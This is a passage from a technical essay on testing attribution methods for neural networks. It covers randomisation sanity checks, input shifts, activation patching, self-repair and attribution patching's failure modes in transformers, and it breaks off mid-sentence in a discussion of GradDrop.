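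The active filters add up to a picture of the patch. If a patch activates 1,000 filters, one class will have positive output weights on about 500 of them, and another class on a different 500. Guided backpropagation adds up only the filters with positive weights, so it reproduces the patch for either class. The true gradient uses all 1,000 with their signs, so the picture of the patch cancels, leaving noise that depends on the weights.

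The effect depends on the patches being small, because it takes fewer filters to reproduce a small patch. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a fully connected layer of 70,000 units reproduced an image less well than a convolutional layer of 64 filters.

Guided backpropagation depends to some extent on training. In a trained VGG-16, the filters discard some patches, such as those without edges, so the method recovers only part of the image. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the dense layers above them, the guided map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The guided map hardly changed, although the ordinary gradient map changed greatly.

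Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods with altered backward rules also ignore the later layers. One common rule divides a neuron's credit among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so each layer multiplies the credit by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

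A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes three quarters of its credit to the neuron directly below it and a quarter to the other. If all the credit starts at the first neuron, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 one layer down, and 0.5005 and 0.4995 ten layers down. If it starts at the second neuron, the shares ten layers down are 0.4995 and 0.5005, so the map is almost the same whichever class we ask about.

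This theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Of the methods that alter the backpropagation rule, only DeepLIFT passed the tests, because it lets positive and negative credit affect each other. Gradient × activation uses the true gradient, so neither failure applies to it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories explain only individual behaviours of the altered methods, and proposes one theory to explain several of these behaviours.

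### Randomising above or below a hidden layer

In gradient × activation at a hidden layer, the activations depend only on the weights below the layer. The gradient depends on the weights above it and on the activations, which determine which later ReLUs are on. Randomising only the weights above the layer therefore leaves its activations unchanged and tests only the gradient.

Suppose a hidden layer has activations of 4, 0 and 1, and the output is their weighted sum with weights 1, 3 and −2. The scores, each an activation times its weight, are 4, 0 and −2. If we replace the weights with −2, 1 and 1, the scores become −8, 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are exactly right, as they always are for a weighted sum, but their ranking by absolute value is the same. A test that requires this ranking to change when the weights change would therefore fail a method that makes no errors.

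Randomising only the lower layers misleads in the other direction. Raw activations would pass this test because they would change, even though they don't depend on the output. Saliency correctly measures sensitivity but would fail, because its scores in this example would stay at 1, 3 and 2. A better test randomises the layers below and above the activations separately and compares signed scores.

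Another test keeps the weights fixed and changes the output being explained. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for an image's correct class with maps for a random class. Methods that ignore later layers produced maps with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, while the others gave 0.4 to 0.8. For hidden activations, this test checks whether the scores respond to the output metric, without altering the network.

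Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about maps over the input in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, no network built on top of them can use it, so a correct map must leave it blank before and after the layers above are randomised. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. They also show that channels with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above them are random.

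Skip connections make the test even harder to interpret. After a single layer in ResNet-34 was randomised, the logits for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones, because the signal could bypass that layer. The network's output had partly survived, so an attribution map that hardly changed was correct. Transformers also have skip connections, so we may learn little from randomising a single attention or MLP layer.

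The similarity measure also favours noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the variances are equal and C is negligible, this is just the correlation between the patches. Adding independent noise with the same variance to both maps halves it. A method can therefore look more sensitive to the weights simply because its maps are noisier, as gradients are in networks where they shatter.

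Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a test that blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. I don't think this shows that guided backpropagation explains why the network chose one class over another. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that recovers the object's outline can do well on this test without using the class.

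### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to the digit. Similar maps for the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores the network.

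They designed tasks where the trained and random networks should use different parts of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In both tasks, the guided maps highlighted the object that determined the label, while maps from a random network did not single it out.

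The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that the guided map can depend on training. It is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. Baboons never affect the label in the second task, so the convolutional layers can learn to discard them, and the guided map would then omit them for every class. A harder test would be to produce maps for two classes that both appear in the image and both affect the network's output.

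Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that an explanation must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Passing shows only that the map isn't determined by the image and the architecture alone, so random noise would pass too. Grad-CAM passed, though it can highlight areas with no connection to the output, as in the modified VGG-16.

Some later work concludes too much from passing the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a vision transformer greatly changed the paper's attribution maps, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't show this, although it may be true.

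### Shifting the input

A different test makes a change that should leave the attribution the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a fixed vector m to every input and changed the first layer's constant terms to compensate. If a neuron originally computes w · x + b, the new constant is b − w · m, so

w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

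If a constant m is added to the input and the first-layer biases are adjusted to cancel it, every later activation, every gradient and the output stay the same. In a test on a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy, the pixel values were shifted from a scale of 0 to 1 to one of −1 to 0. Gradients and guided backpropagation each gave the same maps before and after the shift, but gradient × input changed by m times the gradient. Guided backpropagation passes because it uses only the weights and which units are on, so this test doesn't reveal its main weakness.

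Shifting the input data changed the integrated gradients attributions when the baseline was zero but not when it was a black image, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. When the shift was a checkerboard, the black baseline no longer moved with the data, and the checkerboard appeared in the attribution map. Another shift was designed to make a cat appear in the gradient × input map of a digit.

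The same algebra applies to hidden layers. Suppose the output is M = 2h + 1 and h is 3, so gradient × activation with a zero baseline gives 6. If we store h + 10 instead and change the constant to −19, the output is the same, but the score becomes 26. If we instead use the activation from another input, where h is 1, as the baseline, the score is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 before the shift and 2 × (13 − 11) = 4 after it. A baseline taken from another run of the same network avoids the problem because it shifts with the activations, while a fixed baseline does not.

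### Random language models as a control

Researchers now apply the random-weight test to other tools for interpreting language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the 2023 Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random.

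To score a feature, one language model writes a description of what activates it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are ones that activate the feature. In the largest model tested, scores for features from the trained and random versions overlapped, and both were well above those from a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. In the smallest models, features from random networks scored noticeably lower than features from trained ones.

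Heap and colleagues found that the features differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers. A random network can preserve a token's identity, and a description such as "responds to the word *Tuesday*" is easy to score. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores don't prove that sparse autoencoders learn more from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

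Researchers often give high-scoring features readable labels and treat them as steps in the model's reasoning. Even if a label correctly describes a feature's activity and the score correctly measures its effect, neither shows that training produced the feature.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones. If k of the random networks give a result at least as strong as the trained one, the p-value is

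(1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from hidden activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

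A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and the last of them did clearly better than random layers. Most of the information the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings, but the trained layers added some.

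For attribution methods, the paper suggests comparing trained and random networks on how well scores correlate with the measured effects of interventions. I think this would be a mistake if the aim is to judge the method, because an accurate method should predict those effects in a random network too. Comparing with random networks is more useful for judging a claim about the trained model. Suppose five attention heads receive most of the credit for an answer. If five heads receive just as much in random networks of the same design, the concentration alone is no evidence of a learned mechanism, even if every score is exact.

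## What should an attribution score be checked against?

Nobody knows the true credits for a trained network's activations, so researchers have to check attribution scores against something else they can measure. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 23.5% had either skipped checking faithfulness or assumed it.

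For a hidden activation, the usual check is activation patching, but the result depends on the replacement value, the run, and how the later layers respond.

### Zero, the mean, or another input's value

Suppose an attention head writes the vector (1, 0) for landmarks in Rome and (0, 1) for landmarks in Paris, and the two occur equally often. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with (0, 0), and mean ablation replaces it with (½, ½). The head never writes either replacement, so the later layers have never had to process them.

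A value from another prompt is at least one that the head really writes. However, the rest of the network still holds values from the original prompt, and the combination may never occur. Take

M = h₁ + (h₁ − h₂)²

and suppose that h₁ = h₂ on every real input, so the squared term is always zero. Both activations are 3 on one input and 1 on another, so M is 3 and then 1. Patching only h₁ from 3 to 1 gives M = 1 + 4 = 5, a rise of 2. The gradient with respect to h₁ is 1, so the linear estimate is a fall of 2, which is also the real difference between the two inputs. Judged against the patch, the estimate has the wrong sign, but the disagreement comes entirely from a term that does nothing on any real input.

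Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured a side effect of this kind. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller scale and the remaining components contribute more to the output. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had contributed positively to it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale fixed while patching.

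That advice suits someone who wants to know what a head does in normal operation. An engineer who plans to delete the head to save computation should instead set its output to zero, because deleting the head has the same effect.

### Restoring a part or removing it

Patching between two prompts can go in either direction. The model shows the behaviour being studied in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. Researchers can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour (denoising), or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether it breaks the behaviour (noising). Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, warn that the two methods aren't symmetric.

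In their example, a component combines two others, A and B, as a logical gate. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Formula | Output when A is restored in the corrupted run | Output when A is corrupted in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A × B | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR | A + B − A × B | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |

For the AND gate, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still missing, but corrupting either part breaks the behaviour. For the OR gate, one part is enough, so restoring either part recovers the behaviour and corrupting only one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss both parts of one kind of gate.

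The linear estimate misses the same effects that patching misses. The gradient with respect to A is B for the AND gate and 1 − B for the OR gate. In the corrupted run, it is 0 for AND and 1 for OR, and in the clean run these values are reversed. They match the patching effects exactly because each gate's formula is linear in A when B is fixed. But if we take the gradient in the clean run and compare it with the effects of patching into the corrupted run, the estimate looks completely wrong for both gates. A fair test has to take the gradient in the same run that is patched.

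The direction of a patch also affects how much of a chain of components it reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Restoring just one of these four recovers it only if that one is the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of the other three. Restoring an activation therefore tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary, but both tests cover only the difference between the chosen prompts.

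### When the model makes up for the damage

Self-repair complicates the check further, because later layers may compensate for the patch. McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation in their 32-layer model. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer could start adding more to the logit of the model's top token, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering that logit, also lowered it less after the replacement.

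Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the effect can't be a result of training with missing parts.

The two responses affect a linear estimate differently. Suppose a component adds h to a logit and a later MLP layer always takes back 70% of it, so M = h − 0.7h. The gradient is 0.3, and the estimate equals the true total effect. Now suppose a backup component switches on only when the first one is weak:

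M = h + ReLU(4 − h)

At h = 5, the backup is off and M = 5. Removing the first component switches the backup on and leaves M = 4, a drop of 1. But the gradient at h = 5 is 1, so the linear estimate is a drop of 5, which is the direct effect. The gradient includes compensation that is already happening, but not compensation that starts only once the component is removed.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect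 hardly predicted what happened when they replaced the head's output, and sometimes the model did better without that output.

Part of this repair is only the change in the normalisation scale. If the scale goes from S to S′ and no later component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other component has compensated for it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) revisits the subject.

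So a head can have a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, and both numbers are correct. An attribution method that reports 0.5 has failed only if it was supposed to estimate the total effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, which only has to decide whether each component is included. They say a few components matter far more than the rest and usually remain detectable after partial repair. Components near the cut-off can still be misclassified.

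### What complete and linear scores can't guarantee

Some attribution methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model, however carefully we choose the patch. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features), can do no better than random guessing at inferring some kinds of model behaviour. The theorem covers questions about how the output responds to changes near the actual input. It assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model can behave one way near that input and almost any way elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet.

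One activation is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare

M = h² and M = 3h − 2h²

Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives h a score of 1 in both. But raising h to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.21 and lowers the second to 0.88. The score can't distinguish these cases because completeness makes it depend only on the outputs at the two endpoints.

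The same argument works for many activations because integrated gradients are linear in the model. Suppose we add to M a function of h₁ alone that changes between the baseline and the actual value of h₁ but is flat near the actual value. This adds the function's total change to the score of h₁ and leaves the other scores unchanged. We can therefore give h₁ any score without altering how M responds near the actual value of h₁.

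The theorem limits what a rule can guarantee when it uses the scores to predict whether increasing an activation will raise the output. If the rule is guaranteed to catch at least 80% of the cases where the output rises, it can't be guaranteed to avoid a false alarm in more than 20% of the others. Ignoring the scores and predicting a rise at random 80% of the time would do as well.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defends its own method, which learns a ranking of components by training it to preserve the model's behaviour when only the top-ranked ones keep their original values. The paper replies that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so completeness doesn't constrain it, and that the method directly optimises the task the ranking is for. The second argument is much stronger, because a method can violate the theorem's premises and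 still be useless, whereas training on a stated task at least optimises for the right thing.

Another reply is that the theorem describes the worst case, and a trained network may be simpler. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) supports this for tabular data. In this paper, an explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. Gradients are not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, but they become informative when the gradients and curvature are known to be small.

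How well a gradient predicts the effect of changing an activation depends on the curvature. Suppose the gradient is 2 and we raise the activation by 1. If the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, the output must rise by between 1.5 and 2.5. If it can be as large as 10, the output could do anything from falling by 3 to rising by 7, so the gradient doesn't tell us even the direction of the change. We usually don't have such a bound for a hidden layer of a language model, so this argument is more a reason to measure curvature than to trust the scores.

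Some questions can still be answered despite the theorem. Integrated gradients still divide up the change in output between the baseline and the actual value, and the gradient still gives the effect of a very small change. For a specific larger change, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating the task and running the model repeatedly. For a hidden activation, this means patching.

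### Removing inputs and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to avoid the unfamiliar states that deletion creates. Researchers rank the pixels in each image with an attribution method, remove the top-ranked ones, and train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. The test uses five training runs for each method and level of removal, so comparing five methods at five levels requires 125 networks.

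*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly better than the method the paper proposes. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may be the reason, and its own maps did about as well once they were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Scattered missing pixels are easier to fill in from their neighbours than a missing patch, so a blurry map can score better without being more accurate about the network.

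ROAR's deeper weakness is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two features are identical and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit. But if we remove it and retrain, the new network learns to use the second, accuracy doesn't change, and the correct attribution fails the test. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as a better indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Related features cause a similar problem for any ranking meant to apply to more than one network. Two related features can have opposite orders of importance in equally accurate networks, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves from this that no single ranking of every pair of features can match all of those networks.

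Hidden activations are even harder to test this way. Retraining the whole network would change what each activation represents, so researchers would have to freeze the layers up to the activation and retrain only those above. The result would show what the upper layers could learn to do without that activation, which may be very different from what they do now.

### Networks built around a known circuit

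Researchers can also check scores against a circuit they have built into the network. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Its training method assigns each variable of a simple program to a component, such as an attention head. During training, it replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and trains the network to give the output the program would give after the same change to the matching variable. It also trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output.

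The benchmark compared methods for finding these circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. But ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a method that scores connections with integrated gradients. So on these networks, estimating effects from averaged gradients worked about as well as removing connections directly.

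*InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on its networks won't be faithful on leading language models. That inference is reasonable, but success on these networks is weaker evidence. They are easier than ordinary language models in important ways, because their training suppresses everything outside the circuit, while ordinary models have backup heads and many other circuits running at once. The known answer also identifies only which whole heads belong to the circuit, not how much credit each should get. The MIB benchmark uses ordinary language models instead, so it has to score circuits by how well they preserve the model's behaviour.

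### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine several of these concerns in a definition of faithfulness. It has two conditions, and both refer to a stated set of interventions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the measured effect of every intervention in the set, to within a stated tolerance ξ:

|measured change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

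Validity requires the model's training to have included the altered states, or to have prepared the model for them in some other way.

Whether attribution scores are faithful depends on the set of interventions they are checked against and the tolerance for error. For the saturated sum min(1, h₁ + h₂) with both activations at 1, gradient × activation gave each a score of 0 and integrated gradients gave each ½. The zeros are faithful for single removals at any tolerance. The halves are faithful for single and joint removals together only if the tolerance is at least ½.

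Validity is harder to satisfy. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs are part of its training data. They score input tokens with integrated gradients, starting from the mask's embedding, and describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends. Training replaces a token's embedding with the mask's and never uses one in between. Masking the token and running the model again would satisfy their definition better and give the token's exact effect.

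Steerling-8B also passes its hidden state through a layer of labelled concepts just before the final matrix. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so attribution scores exactly match the effects of changes made at that layer. This doesn't extend to the model's steering method, which also adds a concept's direction in earlier layers, because that effect passes through nonlinear steps. The Steerling-8B paper counts an edit to concepts as valid if it keeps to observed ranges or to values sampled in training. Ranges alone aren't enough because, in the earlier example with h₁ = h₂, the values 1 and 3 are both within range but no input produces them together.

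A strict validity requirement would rule out most patching in ordinary language models, because their training never includes replaced activations. That would discard the most direct evidence available about hidden activations. Agreement is an easier requirement to adopt, since anyone can state a set of patches and report how far the scores are from the measured effects. Where training gives no support for the altered states, researchers can repeat the test with several source prompts, and with the normalisation scale both fixed and free. This at least shows how much the measured effect depends on how they made the change.

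## Which parts of a transformer break the linear estimate?

A transformer contains only a few kinds of nonlinear step, so when the linear estimate disagrees with activation patching, we can look for the step responsible. Nanda lists five in *Attribution Patching*: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the product of those weights and the values, the activation function in each MLP layer, layer normalisation, and the softmax over the final logits.

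Nanda also gave the estimate its name. Attribution patching scores every component from the same three passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run a backward pass through the corrupted run and save the gradient of the output metric with respect to each activation.

The score of a component is then

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient in the corrupted run)

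This estimates the effect of restoring the component. We estimate the effect of corrupting it by taking the gradient in the clean run and reversing the difference.

A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, which is 30,000 times as much computation.

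### Results in GPT-2 Small

Nanda compared the estimate with real patching on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". The output metric is the difference between the two names' logits.

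The estimate was close for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers. It was bad for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer. These results come from one task in one small model, and Nanda's write-up describes the project as incomplete. But they fit the theory that a linear estimate should do best when the patch is small compared with the rest of the stream.

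The linear estimate seems to fail at the first MLP layer for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer acts largely as an extension of the token embedding, and later layers use its output to identify the token. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and the points between two of them don't correspond to any token, so there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly there.

### Is layer normalisation to blame?

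Nanda expected the linear estimate to be almost perfect for the residual stream near the last layer, where little remains except normalisation and the final matrix. It wasn't, and the proposed explanation was layer normalisation.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and normalisation divides each vector by its length. If we patch in (0, 1) in place of (1, 0), the normalised vector changes by (−1, 1), but the gradient at (1, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1). The gradient misses the change in the first coordinate because a small step along the vector's own direction changes only its length, which normalisation removes, and the linear estimate extends this to large steps. If the output metric is the first coordinate of the normalised vector, it falls from 1 to 0, while the linear estimate of the change is zero.

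The linear estimate is worst when patching a whole stream, because the patch subtracts the entire old vector, which lies exactly along the current direction. A single head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so the estimate loses much less of it.

One remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, this gives exactly (−1, 1). But it can make the estimate worse for a small patch. If we patch in (0.9, 0.1) instead, the ordinary estimate misses the true normalised vector by a distance of 0.01, and the constant-divisor estimate misses it by 0.09. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) analysed this toy model in *AtP* and found that, except in unusual cases, the constant divisor is better when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, and often worse otherwise.

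Many researchers came to see normalisation as the main reason the linear estimate fails. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that they commonly say it "completely breaks things". Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Small. They replaced the divisors with constants, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement to let it adapt. They then patched the residual stream before each block on 480 IOI prompts and compared the errors of attribution patching with those in a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

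If anything, the estimate's errors grew slightly. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the estimate's limitations probably come from the other nonlinear steps.

The geometry above is still correct, and normalisation does distort other measurements. One common shortcut estimates a head's direct effect by holding the final normalisation divisor fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, its error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. Without normalisation, the error was zero. But if two or three nonlinear steps are each enough to make an estimate inaccurate, removing one of them won't fix it, and this seems to be true in the residual stream.

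### A poor estimate that finds good circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores the connections between components, called edges. An edge's score is the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts, times the gradient at the receiving component's input. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

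Researchers tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits had already been worked out by hand: IOI, completing a date range with a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. EAP recovered the known circuit better than the much slower ACDC on two of the tasks, but one version of ACDC did better on the third.

EAP succeeded even though its scores can be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues checked them on the documentation task, which uses a model small enough to patch every edge. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

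The slope alone doesn't show that, because noise in the estimates also flattens a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two spreads, which is 1.02. The estimates were therefore about as spread out as the true effects, but often wrong about which edges had large effects. The overestimates among the outliers were real, though. When Syed and colleagues moved those edges gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from its initial slope overestimated the total change.

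A weak correlation is compatible with finding the right edges because a circuit needs only a cut-off between edges that are in and edges that are out. Consider six edges, of which the first three matter:

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have an R² of only 0.25 and rank the important edges in reverse order, but keeping the top three still gives exactly the right circuit. Most edges in a real model matter very little, which makes it easier to find the right circuit even with poor estimates.

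EAP and ACDC were also scored on how well they matched circuits that people had drawn, not on how well they matched the patching effect. Those circuits can include redundant parts whose removal changes little. Nanda noticed that attribution patching sometimes flags backup heads in GPT-2 Small even though the model compensates for them fully under a real patch. This kind of error would count as a success when scored against the human circuit. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that human-made circuits are imperfect. They also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, which is a good reason to use the linear scores for a first selection and real patches for the final one.

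Some metrics can also make the linear estimate useless. The ACDC paper recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the altered output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unaltered run is a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the logit difference.

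### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives because patching the highest-scoring components quickly reveals any false positives. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, which is too many to patch them all in search of false negatives.

In a comparison of the estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B, many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys. These feed directly into the attention softmax, which is flat when one position already has almost all the weight.

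If an attention head attends to two positions with scores of 6 and 0, the first position's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975. A patch that lowers its score to 0 reduces the weight to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. The slope of the softmax at a score of 6 is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, which misses 97% of the effect.

The direction of the patch matters too. If the current score is 0 and we patch in a score of 6, the slope is 0.25, so the estimated change in attention weight is 1.5. This is three times the true change of 0.50 and exceeds the maximum attention weight of 1.

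The remedy, called the QK fix, replaces the gradient with an exact calculation at the one step where the gradient fails. For each patched query or key, it calculates the new attention weights exactly, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. In the example, suppose the metric rises by 4 for each unit of weight on the first position and doesn't depend on the weight on the second. The ordinary estimate is −0.06, while the corrected one is −0.50 × 4 = −2. Everything after the attention weights is still a linear approximation.

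For queries, this means combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as running the attention layers once. Each key affects the weights of every later token, so recalculating all the weights for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. A shortcut reduces this to the square of the length, the same as ordinary attention. Changing one key changes only one score for each query, so the weights on the other positions stay in the same proportion to one another. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first falls to 0.4, the other two must become 0.4 and 0.2. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

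### Effects that cancel

The other common false negative can occur without saturation, when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the output and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives a total of 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

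Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking a component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

In the example, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through a single later layer of a 24-layer model. Blocking that layer gives 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01 as before. The score is

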